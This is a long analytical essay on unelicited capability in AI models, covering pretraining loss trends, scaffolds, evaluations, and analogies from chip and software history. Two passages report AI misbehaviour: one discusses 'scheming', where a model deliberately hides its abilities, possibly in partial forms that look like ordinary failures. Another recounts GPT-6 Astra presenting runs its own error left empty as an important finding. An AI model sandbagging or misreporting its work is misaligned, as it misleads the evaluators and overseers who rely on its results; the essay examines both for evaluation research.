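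His forecast also assumes the training method stays the same. A developer that finds better problems or a more efficient algorithm could get better results from the same compute, and Ivanov's data suggest that such improvements continued into 2026. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* takes a contrary view about computation per answer. One reader proposed checking whether the cost of running models on long tasks doubles faster than the length of task they can complete. If it does, progress is becoming less affordable.

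Data on released models can't fully show how much further training contributed, because the leading developers changed several things at once. In its study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI notes that more computation per answer, heavier reinforcement learning and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months. Progress sped up on three of its four measures of capability. The exception was WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't concentrated on work under such limits. If so, the gains from reinforcement learning may be largest on tasks similar to those developers train for, and a base model might still have a lot of unelicited capability on tasks that nobody has chosen to train for.

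### Whether base models are near a plateau

In early 2025 many people thought that more pretraining would bring little further improvement. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that larger pretraining runs would produce more advanced AI, just as evidence was growing that this method might be "hitting a wall". That view was plausible because the loss of OpenAI's models had barely fallen, from about 0.91 for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 0.902 for o3 two years later. *Don't Worry About the Vase* sees little difference even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and concludes that apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning.

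OpenAI therefore went through something like a stall in its base models for more than two years, but its products still improved a great deal. It wasn't a true stall, because the company's supply of chips kept growing, its rivals kept releasing new models, and it kept looking for a better base model. The period also included the discovery of reasoning training, and another stall might not include a similar discovery.

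Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They excluded an unreleased internal model, whose loss is lower still according to Don't Worry About the Vase. Thirteen models are few for estimating two slopes and the date of the change, and much of the early fall came in the single step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but a fall of this size would be hard to explain as chance.

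Ord suspected the shape of the curve came from the way OpenAI measured it. The test text is code, and newer models train on more code, so they might predict it better without being better at much else. The test set is also small. Ivanov's results weaken the objection about code, because for his 19 models it made little difference whether he measured loss on code, web pages or other text. But his models were open, and OpenAI's could be different.

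Other developers' results also count against a plateau. Palazzolo's *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* reports that Google improved Gemini 3 mainly through pretraining while OpenAI was struggling with it, so OpenAI's flat stretch may have come from its own problems rather than a limit of pretraining. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has an unreleased model from November 2026 with a much lower loss and a clearly higher index score than Claude Fable 5.2, its best public model. The same article quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations of training compute. So these improvements didn't require enormous training runs, and a shortage of chips alone might not stop them.

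The faster base models improve, the less attractive it is to keep training an old one. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its index score was 10 points higher. One pair of models is a poor basis for a general ratio, but if this one held, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 would equal a fall in loss of about 0.06. A fall that large would take nearly three years at OpenAI's old pace and less than five months at its new one.

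### Whether training counts as elicitation

The same measurements imply a larger reserve of unelicited capability if elicitation includes post-training. If it includes only prompts, scaffolds and longer answers, GPT-4o had a modest reserve in mid-2024 and o1 was a new model. Counting reinforcement learning as well raises the reserve of a base model like GPT-4o's to at least 15 points on Anthropic's index, and to 22 by the time of o3.

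The narrower meaning suits a product that people can use only through the developer's website, since they can't retrain it. The broader meaning suits a model whose weights are public or might be stolen, though the budget still matters. Scher's test statement allows a tenth of pretraining compute. The first two rows of the cost table fall within that limit, and the third uses ten times the limit.

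The same choice determines what training a halt would still allow. A limit on pretraining loss, which Pachocki has proposed, would still allow all the training that separated o3 from GPT-4o. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki acknowledges this gap. Kaplan warns that developers would turn to more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

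A limit on the compute used in any one training run could leave the same gap. If pretraining a base model takes 10²⁵ operations, reasoning training at 1% of that takes 10²³, so a limit of 10²⁴ would block pretraining but allow the reasoning training. If all training were halted, developers could improve their models only with prompts, scaffolds and more computation per answer. Developers have already trained current models to use that extra computation, so these models would gain far more from it than GPT-4o could have in 2024.

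## Testing whether developers hold back and whether the gap grows

It is hard to test whether model turnover reduces investment, because companies usually leave no record of the projects they skip because a better model is coming. The projects they pursue are easy to see, but even a company that spends heavily on its coding agent might have spent twice as much if it had expected the current model to last.

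### What companies do with their scaffolds

Anthropic has kept improving Claude Code while releasing new models. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that Opus 4.5 became so useful in late 2025 more because of changes to Claude Code than because of the model's release. Thompson is a technology analyst who first made this argument before he had done much programming with agents. A proper test would run Opus 4.5 in both the old and new versions of Claude Code. Still, the claim is believable, since Opus 4.6 scored 18 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2 in one scaffold than in another.

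Microsoft is a more revealing case. In the spring of 2026 it was building a software package for large companies around Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later told Thompson that using Cowork was temporary. Microsoft now has its own scaffold, which it also uses for GitHub and its security products. The scaffold can run OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models, and Microsoft trains its own models inside it by default.

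A scaffold that works with any model keeps most of its value when a new model arrives, so model turnover gives Microsoft little reason to spend less on it. But engineers can't tune a shared scaffold to one model's behavior without risking worse performance with the others. Turnover may therefore affect what companies build more than how much they spend. They would invest in tools and context management, which stay useful when models change, and neglect fixes for one model's weaknesses. Automated search can now find many of those fixes cheaply, so neglecting them may not leave much capability unelicited.

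Training a model inside the scaffold also protects the investment in the scaffold, because each new model can already use it. One participant in a forum discussion from around the time of o3 expected companies to go further. He thought a few general-purpose tools and a lot of reinforcement learning could provide most or all of the benefits of an elaborate scaffold, and that developers were already moving that way. If so, a company might delete half of its scaffold and still do more elicitation than before.

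Spending on agents can also mislead, because it doesn't test the claim about turnover. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of $23,000 a day for coding agents. This is elicitation in the sense that more computation can improve the result. But the researcher gets the result that day, so the prospect of a better model next month gives little reason to spend less. Turnover should discourage only work that takes months to justify the effort.

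Where companies do seem to neglect elicitation, low revenue may explain it better than the turnover of models does. Commenters under Alfour's post pointed out that Anthropic earns a lot from coding and, at the time, seemed to earn little from models that operate a computer through its screen. One commenter guessed that people had put at least ten times as much work into Claude Code's scaffold as into the scaffolds for Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue open-ended goals. Neither experiment earned Anthropic any money, so a stall in new models might not have led to much more work on their scaffolds.

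Most of this evidence is testimony, and some of it comes from people with products to sell. Nadella has a commercial reason to describe Microsoft as independent of any one supplier. Surveys of companies that have postponed AI projects would have a similar weakness, because a company can say it is waiting for better models when nobody there wanted the project. It would be more useful to ask companies about expected release dates and investment plans separately, then compare the answers. Weiss did something like this with circuit board manufacturers.

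Engineers' behaviour around model releases would be much stronger evidence than a large budget or an interview. Open-source coding agents have public records of every change to their code. If model turnover discourages investment, developers should start fewer large, model-specific projects when they expect a release soon, and more when a release is delayed. The analysis should exclude changes that only make the software compatible with a new model, since those will cluster around releases anyway. It should also cover agents that depend on different companies' models, so that agents affected by one company's delay can be compared with agents that aren't.

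### Whether the gap is growing

Even if companies do hold back, the gap may not be growing. If P* is the newest model's potential performance with a given elicitation budget and P is its performance now, the gap G = P* − P changes over a year by

ΔG = ΔP* − ΔP

The gap grows when new models add capability faster than developers draw it out in working products. Suppose last year's coding agent fixed 40 of 100 test bugs and could have fixed 60 after three months of work, while this year's fixes 57 and could fix 75 after the same amount of work. Potential performance rose by 15 points and actual performance by 17, so the gap shrank from 20 points to 18 even though progress was rapid.

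Only P is easy to observe. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the evaluators estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed most of the speed-up to AI's own contribution to research.

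The estimate is about what models actually do, so it belongs to ΔP and doesn't show that the gap is growing. Faster growth in P alone shrinks the gap, which grows only if potential performance rises faster than P. That might be happening, since OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026, but nobody knows how many points that fall adds to potential performance.

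The choice of unit matters more when progress speeds up. If Anthropic's gap stayed the same in points while its rate of progress doubled, a gap that used to equal 12 months of progress would equal 6. Over METR's range, it would equal 4 to 9 months.

A simple calculation also shows why a persistent gap need not keep growing. Suppose each new base model raises potential performance by d points, and developers draw out a fraction f of the gap before the next one arrives. Suppose also that all their improvements carry over. Just before each release, the gap settles at

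G = d(1 − f) / f

If d is 5 points and developers draw out half the gap in the 3.5 months between releases, G is 5 points, because each release raises the gap to 10 points and developers then halve it. If releases come twice as often but each adds only 2.5 points, developers draw out only 29% of the gap between releases, and G is about 6 points. If each release adds the full 5 points at that faster pace, G is about 12.

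More frequent releases therefore make little difference in this example unless they also bring faster progress. The gap keeps growing only if progress in base models keeps accelerating or developers get slower at drawing out capability. Reinforcement learning and automatic scaffold search should make developers faster at this, at least on tasks that a computer can grade. Losing some improvements at each change of model would widen the gap.

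Some recent progress may have come from using up unelicited capability in base models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, calculates that the length of tasks models can complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of developers' available compute. On this view, reinforcement learning was drawing capability out of base models faster than pretraining was adding it, which couldn't go on indefinitely.

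Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR was still finding exponential growth on some kinds of task as of November 2026. This is some evidence against the idea that the reserve is running out. But base models also improved quickly in 2026, which could have hidden a fall in the gains from reinforcement learning.

### The argument under Alfour's post

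Alfour's critics had already raised most of these points in 2025. One guessed that the gap had stayed level or shrunk since GPT-4. He argued that reinforcement learning had drawn out much of the easily reached capability, and that there was good reason to expect it to work at least on the kinds of task that developers train for. He thought that spending far more on each task, perhaps as much as a person's wages or more, might give results 6 to 12 months sooner. Epoch AI estimates that its capability index rises by 16.6 points a year, so this would be 8 to 17 points.

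The same commenter accepted that models might be poorly elicited on messy tasks with no clear way to check the answer. He proposed a rough upper bound based on programming and maths, where developers have trained models intensively. The bound assumes that, with equally good elicitation, a model would do as well on messy tasks as it does on programming and maths tasks of similar difficulty. He admitted that it isn't easy to decide which tasks are of similar difficulty. He also made an exception for biological weapons, where he found it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation would make models much more helpful to an attacker.

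Alfour answered that the gap had grown in some respects and shrunk in others. He said it grows because companies put most of their money and research into scaling, and shrinks because people find the easiest improvements first. His main point was that the gap exists and that people consistently underestimate it. He said an evaluator who thinks a model is safe is implicitly claiming to be better at elicitation than the engineers of the next two, five or ten years. This answer supports his warning about safety tests, but in it he no longer clearly claims that the gap is growing.

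Another commenter cited METR's experience. METR had worked hard to improve its scaffolds on its own benchmarks, and by its own tests they beat many of the commercial scaffolds then available. This was a low bar, since some of those did worse than a very basic scaffold on METR's kind of task. METR still gained less from the work than it would have by waiting six months for AI companies to improve their post-training. He added that Claude Opus 4 scored about 67% on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, with little more than a command line, compared with 74% in a better scaffold. He doubted that the best scaffold available in three years would have changed METR's results drastically.

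This is good evidence that scaffolding alone added little to coding agents at the time. It is much weaker evidence that the gap was small, because METR could have waited for later post-training, which also counts as elicitation if it uses the same base model. The commenter recognized this. The success of reasoning models had persuaded him that models had held unused capability for post-training to draw out, and he didn't know how much remained.

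Alfour objected that METR doesn't build coding agents for a living, and that Cursor and Claude Code exist because their scaffolds are valuable. The commenter replied that the makers of these tools, unlike companies releasing new models, don't advertise SWE-bench scores. Both could be right, because a scaffold can make a product much more useful without helping much on a benchmark that already supplies a clear task and automatic tests. Outside programming, scaffolds sometimes produced quick gains. In about two weeks, the AI search company Perplexity built its own version of OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that writes research reports. Perplexity's version scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, compared with about 27% for OpenAI's. Two weeks leaves little time for training, so most of the result probably came from the scaffold and the underlying model.

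The commenters disagreed most about messy work. One blamed poor elicitation for agents' mistakes in Vending-Bench and AI Village, because he saw far fewer such mistakes in Claude Code. He quoted Anthropic's account of Project Vend, in which Claude ran a small shop poorly. Anthropic attributed many of Claude's mistakes to a lack of scaffolding, meaning more careful prompts and easier-to-use business tools. Another commenter replied that models may simply be worse at operating a computer than at programming. Comparing error rates in two different jobs can't show which explanation is right. Testing them would require running the shop again with better tools.

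A more sceptical commenter wanted an example of a useful task that current models failed at but could do with a general scaffold. In his experience, models failed because they weren't intelligent enough, for instance to answer questions about complicated code they hadn't seen before or to fix difficult bugs. He also thought a model shouldn't get full credit for succeeding with a detailed prompt written for one task, since a person had done some of the thinking.

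Alfour compared this to assuming that markets are efficient. He argued that in three years people would know how to get more out of models, just as they already knew more than they had three years earlier, and that failing to think of an example in advance was informative only if someone had spent time trying. His point is fair, but it would be equally true whether the remaining improvements were large or tiny. The sceptic's examples have a different weakness. Models have become much better at fixing difficult bugs since 2025, but this doesn't show whether the 2025 models could have fixed them with better methods.

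One participant suggested, without holding the view strongly, that the gap might grow. If today's elicitation methods would fail on a sufficiently advanced system, they may get gradually less effective before then. People usually discuss this in connection with "scheming", in which a model deliberately hides what it can do. He thought evaluators were wrong to treat scheming as either present or absent, and could miss a partial form because it looked like an ordinary failure. If he is right, f in the calculation above would fall as models improved. The argument may be right, but no measurements support it.

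### Weak judgement on open-ended work

METR tested some of this in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks to METR's collection, along with open-ended tasks that required judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

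The newest models had still improved a lot. METR rated models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, while the best models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The bar must be lower than actual usefulness. The improvement rules out a permanent limit shared by all language models, but it doesn't show whether last year's models lacked the ability or needed better training. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish.

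Epoch AI graded its tests of AI models by hand against the standard it expects of its own staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or learning from examples. Even after being shown many of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

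While running a trial experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A scaffold could easily prevent this mistake by flagging empty answers. But writing a rule for every way an experiment can go wrong would be much harder, and knowing when a surprising result is probably an error is a large part of a researcher's job.

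*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch's capability index. The benchmarks in the index largely don't measure whatever produced this 17-point difference. If the two base models are about equally good, much of the difference must come from post-training, and GPT-6.2 Astra has unelicited capability on this kind of work. But the base models may be unequal, since better post-training can bring a product with a weaker base model up to the same index score.

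Hong also found that models tended to settle for their first attempt at research tasks and preferred their own work to better work by people. A scaffold can make a model produce ten attempts, but this helps only if something can identify the best one. In the Terminal-Bench experiment by Wang and colleagues, models choosing among their own answers achieved less than a third of the available gain. Open-ended research has no automatic test for identifying the best attempt, so weak judgement limits both the first attempt and the usual methods for improving on it. Training might remove this limit if developers could collect enough reliable human ratings.

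Epoch AI ran a more direct test with *Earthborne Rangers*, a card game. In the basic version, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played ten times, taking their own notes and trying to learn from their mistakes, which they did badly. Epoch AI then gave them detailed information about the game and all the tactical and strategic advice an experienced player could think of. This "max elicitation" version raised their scores by only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, leaving them well below the expert human score of 20.

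Missing advice was therefore not the main problem. The models either couldn't apply the advice or needed something the player hadn't thought to write down. This is a good reason to doubt that better instructions would solve most failures of judgement. Reinforcement learning might still help, because a model could learn from thousands of games to use a strategy that it couldn't follow from a written guide. Whether the failure is a real limit depends on whether the elicitation budget includes training.

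Work inside AI companies shows the same unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, as Udinmwen reports. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). A computer can check much of that code for speed and correct output, so a lack of automatic grading probably doesn't explain the failures by itself.

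*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in internal work with the length forecast from benchmarks. The forecast length, estimated from Epoch AI's index and METR's tasks, was 33 times the length in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times the length in Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Naam concludes that the benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

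The same numbers could instead point to a large and growing reserve. A commenter replying to Alfour proposed a rough upper bound, which takes benchmark performance as what a model could do on messy work if developers elicited it equally well. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress on METR's earlier estimate that task length doubled every four months. That is well above the same commenter's figure of 6 to 12 months for heavier computation. But 20 months is a loose upper bound, because the benchmark figure is extrapolated rather than measured directly, and real work is harder in ways that its length doesn't capture. For example, an employee may know why the last three attempts failed, while the agent has only the code. Giving the agent that history would be elicitation, but it might need a better base model to judge well what the history means.

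Epoch AI is similarly cautious about its finding that progress has accelerated. The three measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and maths, and it may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. If base models are getting better at everything but later training mainly draws out abilities that a computer can grade, the gap could shrink in programming and grow elsewhere, which a single figure for the whole gap would not show.

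### Running old models with today's methods

One of Alfour's critics suggested asking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with the best elicitation. The answer could settle much of the argument. An experimenter could test this by giving an old base model today's post-training and a good modern scaffold, then comparing it with a current model on tasks that neither was trained on. Both models should get the same budget for training and for each answer. Each should also have a scaffold that suits it, because a modern scaffold may rely on abilities that an old model lacks.

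Running all four combinations of old and new gives the most information. With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| | Methods from 18 months ago | Today's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Base model from 18 months ago | 40% | 52% |
| Today's base model | 48% | 65% |

The old model has gained 12 points, so it had at least that much unelicited capability 18 months ago. It still falls 13 points short of today's best system. If ordinary products reached 52% ten months ago, better methods have moved the old model forward by eight months. Today's methods help the new model more, adding 17 points, perhaps because it can use tools better.

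That last comparison doesn't prove that the gap is growing. Existing methods have already drawn out the new model's 17 points, and its remaining gap is what next year's methods will add. To test for growth, the experimenter would have to give every generation one year of improvements, comparing each model's score at release with its score using the methods available a year later. If the gain was 8 points for models from 2023, 12 for those from 2024 and 16 for those from 2025, the gap would be growing in points. Testing them all with today's methods would favour the oldest models, which would have had three years of improvements instead of one.

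The answer would always come late, because a year of hindsight on a model released today takes a year to get. It would also depend on whether newer models were allowed to help. If a newer model wrote the old model's scaffold or supplied its training examples, some of the gain would not be available if releases stalled. This help could matter a lot, since newer models in *HarnessOpt-Bench* consistently found larger improvements than the earliest ones. The experimenter could run the test once with the help and once without it.

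Some existing results come close to parts of this test. The most favourable to Alfour is the step from GPT-4o to o3, which gained 22 points on Anthropic's internal index (separate from Epoch AI's) in less than a year, at almost the same pretraining loss. But people know about this case because the new method worked so well, so it can't represent a typical year.

Ivanov's estimate, from 19 open-weight models, is less selective. At a fixed pretraining loss, their scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the overall gain of 13.3 points a year among the best open-weight reasoning models. He compared different models with similar losses rather than retraining old ones, so the newer models may have had advantages that loss doesn't capture. His formula also assumes a constant yearly gain, so it can't show whether the gap was growing. Fitting separate rates for 2025 and 2026 would begin to test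 this, but 19 models are probably too few to detect anything but a large change.

Outsiders could run the full test on open-weight models, which remain available indefinitely. Only the developers of the leading closed models have the base models and training systems needed to run it on those. A developer could do so at modest cost by giving one retired base model the same post-training as a new product and publishing both scores.

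## What happened when other technologies stopped improving

AI models have not yet gone through a long stall, but other technologies have, and their histories record what engineers did next. A useful case must show what stalled, whether engineers had been neglecting other improvements until then, and how much and how quickly performance rose afterwards. The stall must also plausibly have caused the gains, because if performance would have risen anyway, the case shows only that old technology can improve.

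### Computer chips after 2004

A commenter on Scher's post compared elicitation with chipmaking, claiming that nobody invented multi-core processors until Dennard scaling stopped, or used multiple patterning until the wavelength of lithography light stopped getting shorter.

Dennard scaling is a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM published in 1974. Smaller transistors need less electric charge to switch, so they switch faster and give off less heat, as *Neuromorphic engineering* explains. A transistor's power use is roughly proportional to

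C·V²·f

where C is its capacitance, V the voltage and f how often it switches. If engineers divide all its dimensions and its voltage by k, then C falls by a factor of k, V² falls by k², and f can rise by k. Each transistor therefore uses 1/k² as much power. Since k² times as many fit into the same area, the heat per square millimetre stays the same. Shrinking everything by 30% gave chipmakers twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, with no extra heat.

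This stopped working in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. Transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage is fixed, doubling the number of transistors and raising their speed as before doubles the heat. *Spending Moore's Dividend* (Larus, 2008) reports that the performance of a single processor had risen by 40 to 50% a year for three decades. The clock speed of Intel's chips rose more than a thousandfold, from 2 MHz in 1974 to 2.93 GHz in 2006. In the twenty years since, clock speeds have roughly doubled, to about 6 GHz in the fastest desktop chips.

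Chipmakers could still fit more transistors on a chip, and they used them to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. KubeDojo's *The Multicore Wall* lists a 1996 conference paper that had already made the case for this design, and IBM was selling a two-core server chip in 2001. But two cores could at best double a program's speed, and only after programmers had rewritten it. While single processors were getting 45% faster each year, waiting 22 months for a new one gave the same speedup without any rewriting. Most of the industry therefore had a good reason not to adopt multiple cores until the stall, and the stall clearly caused the switch.

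The gains were large but not sudden. On a benchmark that runs many programs side by side, chips became about 30 times faster between 2004 and 2015, according to data summarised in Python Programming Learning Circle's *Beyond Moore's Law*. That is about 36% a year, a little slower than before the stall, and it applies only to work that divides easily. If a share s of a program has to run in sequence, n cores speed it up by a factor of

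1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

which is known as Amdahl's law. With s at 10%, 64 cores make a program less than nine times faster. Old programs gained little without a rewrite, and one rewrite might not be enough. Larus reports the experience of supercomputer programmers that every tenfold increase in the number of processors forced a major redesign.

Specialised processors brought bigger jumps. Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, a chip for running neural networks that it began using in 2015, ran them about 29 times faster than an ordinary processor. But it arrived a decade after the stall, and Google built it because the company suddenly had neural networks to run. The end of Dennard scaling made such chips more attractive but doesn't by itself explain when they arrived.

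### Printing smaller circuits with the same light

Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask. The narrowest lines that one exposure can print in a dense pattern have a width of

w = k₁·λ/NA

where λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and k₁ depends on the process but can't go below 0.25. Until the early 2000s the industry kept shortening the wavelength, from 436 nanometres to 193. The planned next step, to 157, failed. Its eventual successor, extreme ultraviolet light at 13.5 nanometres, did not reach mass production until about 2019.

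Engineers first improved the lens system. Putting water between the lens and the silicon raised NA from about 0.93 to 1.35, which lowered the limit on w from 52 nanometres to 36. To go further, they used multiple patterning. In the simplest version, they print every second line with one mask and the lines in between with another, so neither exposure has to print lines too close together. In another version, they print one set of lines, coat the sides of each line and remove the original, which leaves two thin lines in its place, or four if they repeat the process.

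Engineers turned to multiple patterning, a more awkward method, because the usual one of moving to shorter wavelengths of light had stalled. Few companies would have paid for the extra masks and processing steps if a shorter wavelength had been ready on schedule. Every extra step added cost and another chance of misalignment. Intel's 10-nanometre process relied heavily on multiple patterning and reached volume production about three years late, which the company partly blamed on the number of patterning steps. Multiple patterning and other tricks kept chips improving, but with no sudden jump in the pace. By 2018 chips had about a fifteenth as many transistors as Gordon Moore's 1975 forecast of a doubling every two years implied.

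The chip industry also kept funding work on extreme ultraviolet light throughout the stall. AI developers whose base models stopped improving would presumably keep funding work on better base models too, so they wouldn't put all their freed effort into elicitation.

### Software that relied on faster chips

Programmers had the same incentive as a company deciding whether to improve a scaffold or wait for the next model. In the 1970s, Bill Gates shortened a prompt in a version of the BASIC programming language from "READY" to "OK" to save a few bytes of memory. Larus writes that thirty years later, nobody would mind if a program used twice the resources it needed, as long as it ran acceptably on an ordinary computer. New versions of software tended to use up whatever speed chip designers had added. The minimum hardware requirements that Microsoft recommended for Windows grew at about the same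 rate as the number of transistors on a chip.

Recovering some of this apparent reserve would have meant giving up features, safety and programmers' time. Larus reports that a trivial program in C#, a modern language, needed about five times as much memory as the same program in C, but C# makes programming faster and less error-prone. In one experimental operating system, checks that stop a program from reading memory it shouldn't added about 4.5% to running time. He thinks nobody could have built modern software with the handcrafted methods of the 1970s. He also notes that nobody had systematically measured where the speed went.

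Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed in *There's plenty of room at the Top* how much faster a single program could be made to run. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on an 18-core computer, starting with a straightforward Python program.

| Version | Running time | Speed-up over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 seconds (about 7 hours) | |
| Java | 2,373 seconds | 10.8 |
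| C | 543 seconds | 4.4 |
| Work divided among the cores | 69.8 seconds | 7.8 |
| Matrices split into blocks that fit in fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 18.4 |
| One instruction handles several numbers at once | 1.1 seconds | 3.5 |
| Those instructions chosen by hand | 0.41 seconds | 2.7 |

Together the changes made the program about 63,000 times faster on the same machine. The last version reached about 40% of the processor's theoretical peak, so further tuning of the same algorithm could make it at most two and a half times faster. Engineers can calculate this limit because they know how many operations the chip can perform each second and how many the algorithm needs, but nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent limit for a set of network weights.

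Most applications won't speed up by anything close to 63,000 times, according to an interview published by MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory. The example also started from an unusually slow program. In a version of the exercise from MIT CSAIL course slides, with slightly different steps, the running time falls from 21,042 seconds to 0.39. Intel's ready-made library takes 0.41 seconds. Anyone who had used the library from the start would have had nearly all of the gain, just as an existing open-source scaffold matched most of what automated search achieved in *HarnessOpt-Bench*.

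A more typical kind of waste comes from reusing general programs for narrow jobs. MIT CSAIL's *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter* gives the example of adapting software that recognises many words to recognise only "yes" and "no". If each such shortcut is 80% as efficient as a custom program, a program with twenty of them stacked runs at about 1% of the possible speed. No single shortcut looks bad enough to fix, and removing one makes the program only 25% faster.

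The history of processors suggests that a stall does not release a reserve quickly. Larus predicted in 2008 that tuning would become more important because single processors had stopped getting much faster. Twelve years later, Leiserson and colleagues were still urging programmers to start. Some companies had already done so. Thompson points out that Google and Amazon run such large data centres that even a small improvement saves a lot of money. For most others, a programmer's time cost more than the wasted computation, even after the stall. Many programs were also limited by memory, disks or networks, so faster calculation would not have helped their users.

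*There's Plenty of Room at the Top* predicts that gains from software, algorithms and hardware design will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns. MIT CSAIL adds that the gains may be dramatic at first and that organisations may not know what an effort is worth until they have paid for it.

### Consoles and old computers

Unlike AI models, games consoles stay on sale for years with the same hardware. A studio can expect to use what it learns on one game in the next, and the number of customers grows in the meantime. Late games usually look much better than early ones. *Grand Theft Auto V* (2013) ran on the same two consoles as *Grand Theft Auto IV* (2008), with a larger and more detailed world.

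Good measurements are scarce, and comparing early and late games for the same console is unfair because later games often had bigger budgets and sometimes extra hardware. *Super Mario Bros.* (1985) fitted into 40 kilobytes, while *Kirby's Adventure* (1993), for the same Nintendo console, came on a 768-kilobyte cartridge. The cartridge for *Star Fox* (1993), a Super Nintendo game, contained an additional processor. Part of the improvement players saw on an old console therefore came from hardware in the cartridge.

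*Super Mario 64*, which Nintendo released with its new console in 1996, is a cleaner case. Hobbyists who reconstructed its source code found in 2019 that Nintendo had built the Japanese and American versions without turning on the compiler's optimisations. One of them, Kaze Emanuar, has since rewritten much of the code, and his version can run at up to 60 frames a second on the original console instead of 30. One of the most admired games of its time had therefore left much of the console's capacity unused. Nintendo had moved on to its next console by 2001, and the improvement came two decades later from a hobbyist working for fun.

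Demos, which programmers write to show off what a machine can do, go further. IBM's colour display card for its 1981 personal computer offered 16 colours. In 2015 a demo called *8088 MPH* displayed 1,024 on that hardware by exploiting the way the card's signal produces colour on a composite monitor. That is a surprising gain after 34 years, but a narrow one, because the trick doesn't make a spreadsheet run any faster. Unlike IBM's engineers, people writing such demos also have modern computers, decades of shared documentation and no deadline.

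Software for solving hard problems gives better measurements than games do. SAT solvers, for example, are programs that look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a long list of logical conditions. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compared modern solvers on twenty-year-old computers with twenty-year-old solvers on modern computers. The modern solvers on old hardware did at least as well, so better algorithms had contributed at least as much as two decades of faster chips. This experiment is close to the ideal test for AI, which would apply today's methods to an old base model.

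Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) made a similar calculation for chess. It estimated that an ordinary 1994 desktop computer running 2020 algorithms could have beaten the world champion. In 1997, the IBM supercomputer Deep Blue became the first computer to win a match against him. But developers tuned the modern chess programs by playing enormous numbers of test games on fast modern machines. Programmers with only 1994 hardware could not have done that, and they might have taken far longer to find the same improvements, or never found them.

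Both results show that old hardware had a lot of unused capability. In both cases, people improved the algorithms while chips kept improving, which is evidence against the idea that rapid progress in an underlying technology always draws effort away from work that builds on it.

### ResNet-50 and BERT

Scher thinks the last AI model that researchers fully elicited was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and the one before that was ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2015. Thousands of researchers spent years trying to get them to do different tasks. If he is right, these two models are examples of what researchers can achieve by working on one model for a long time.

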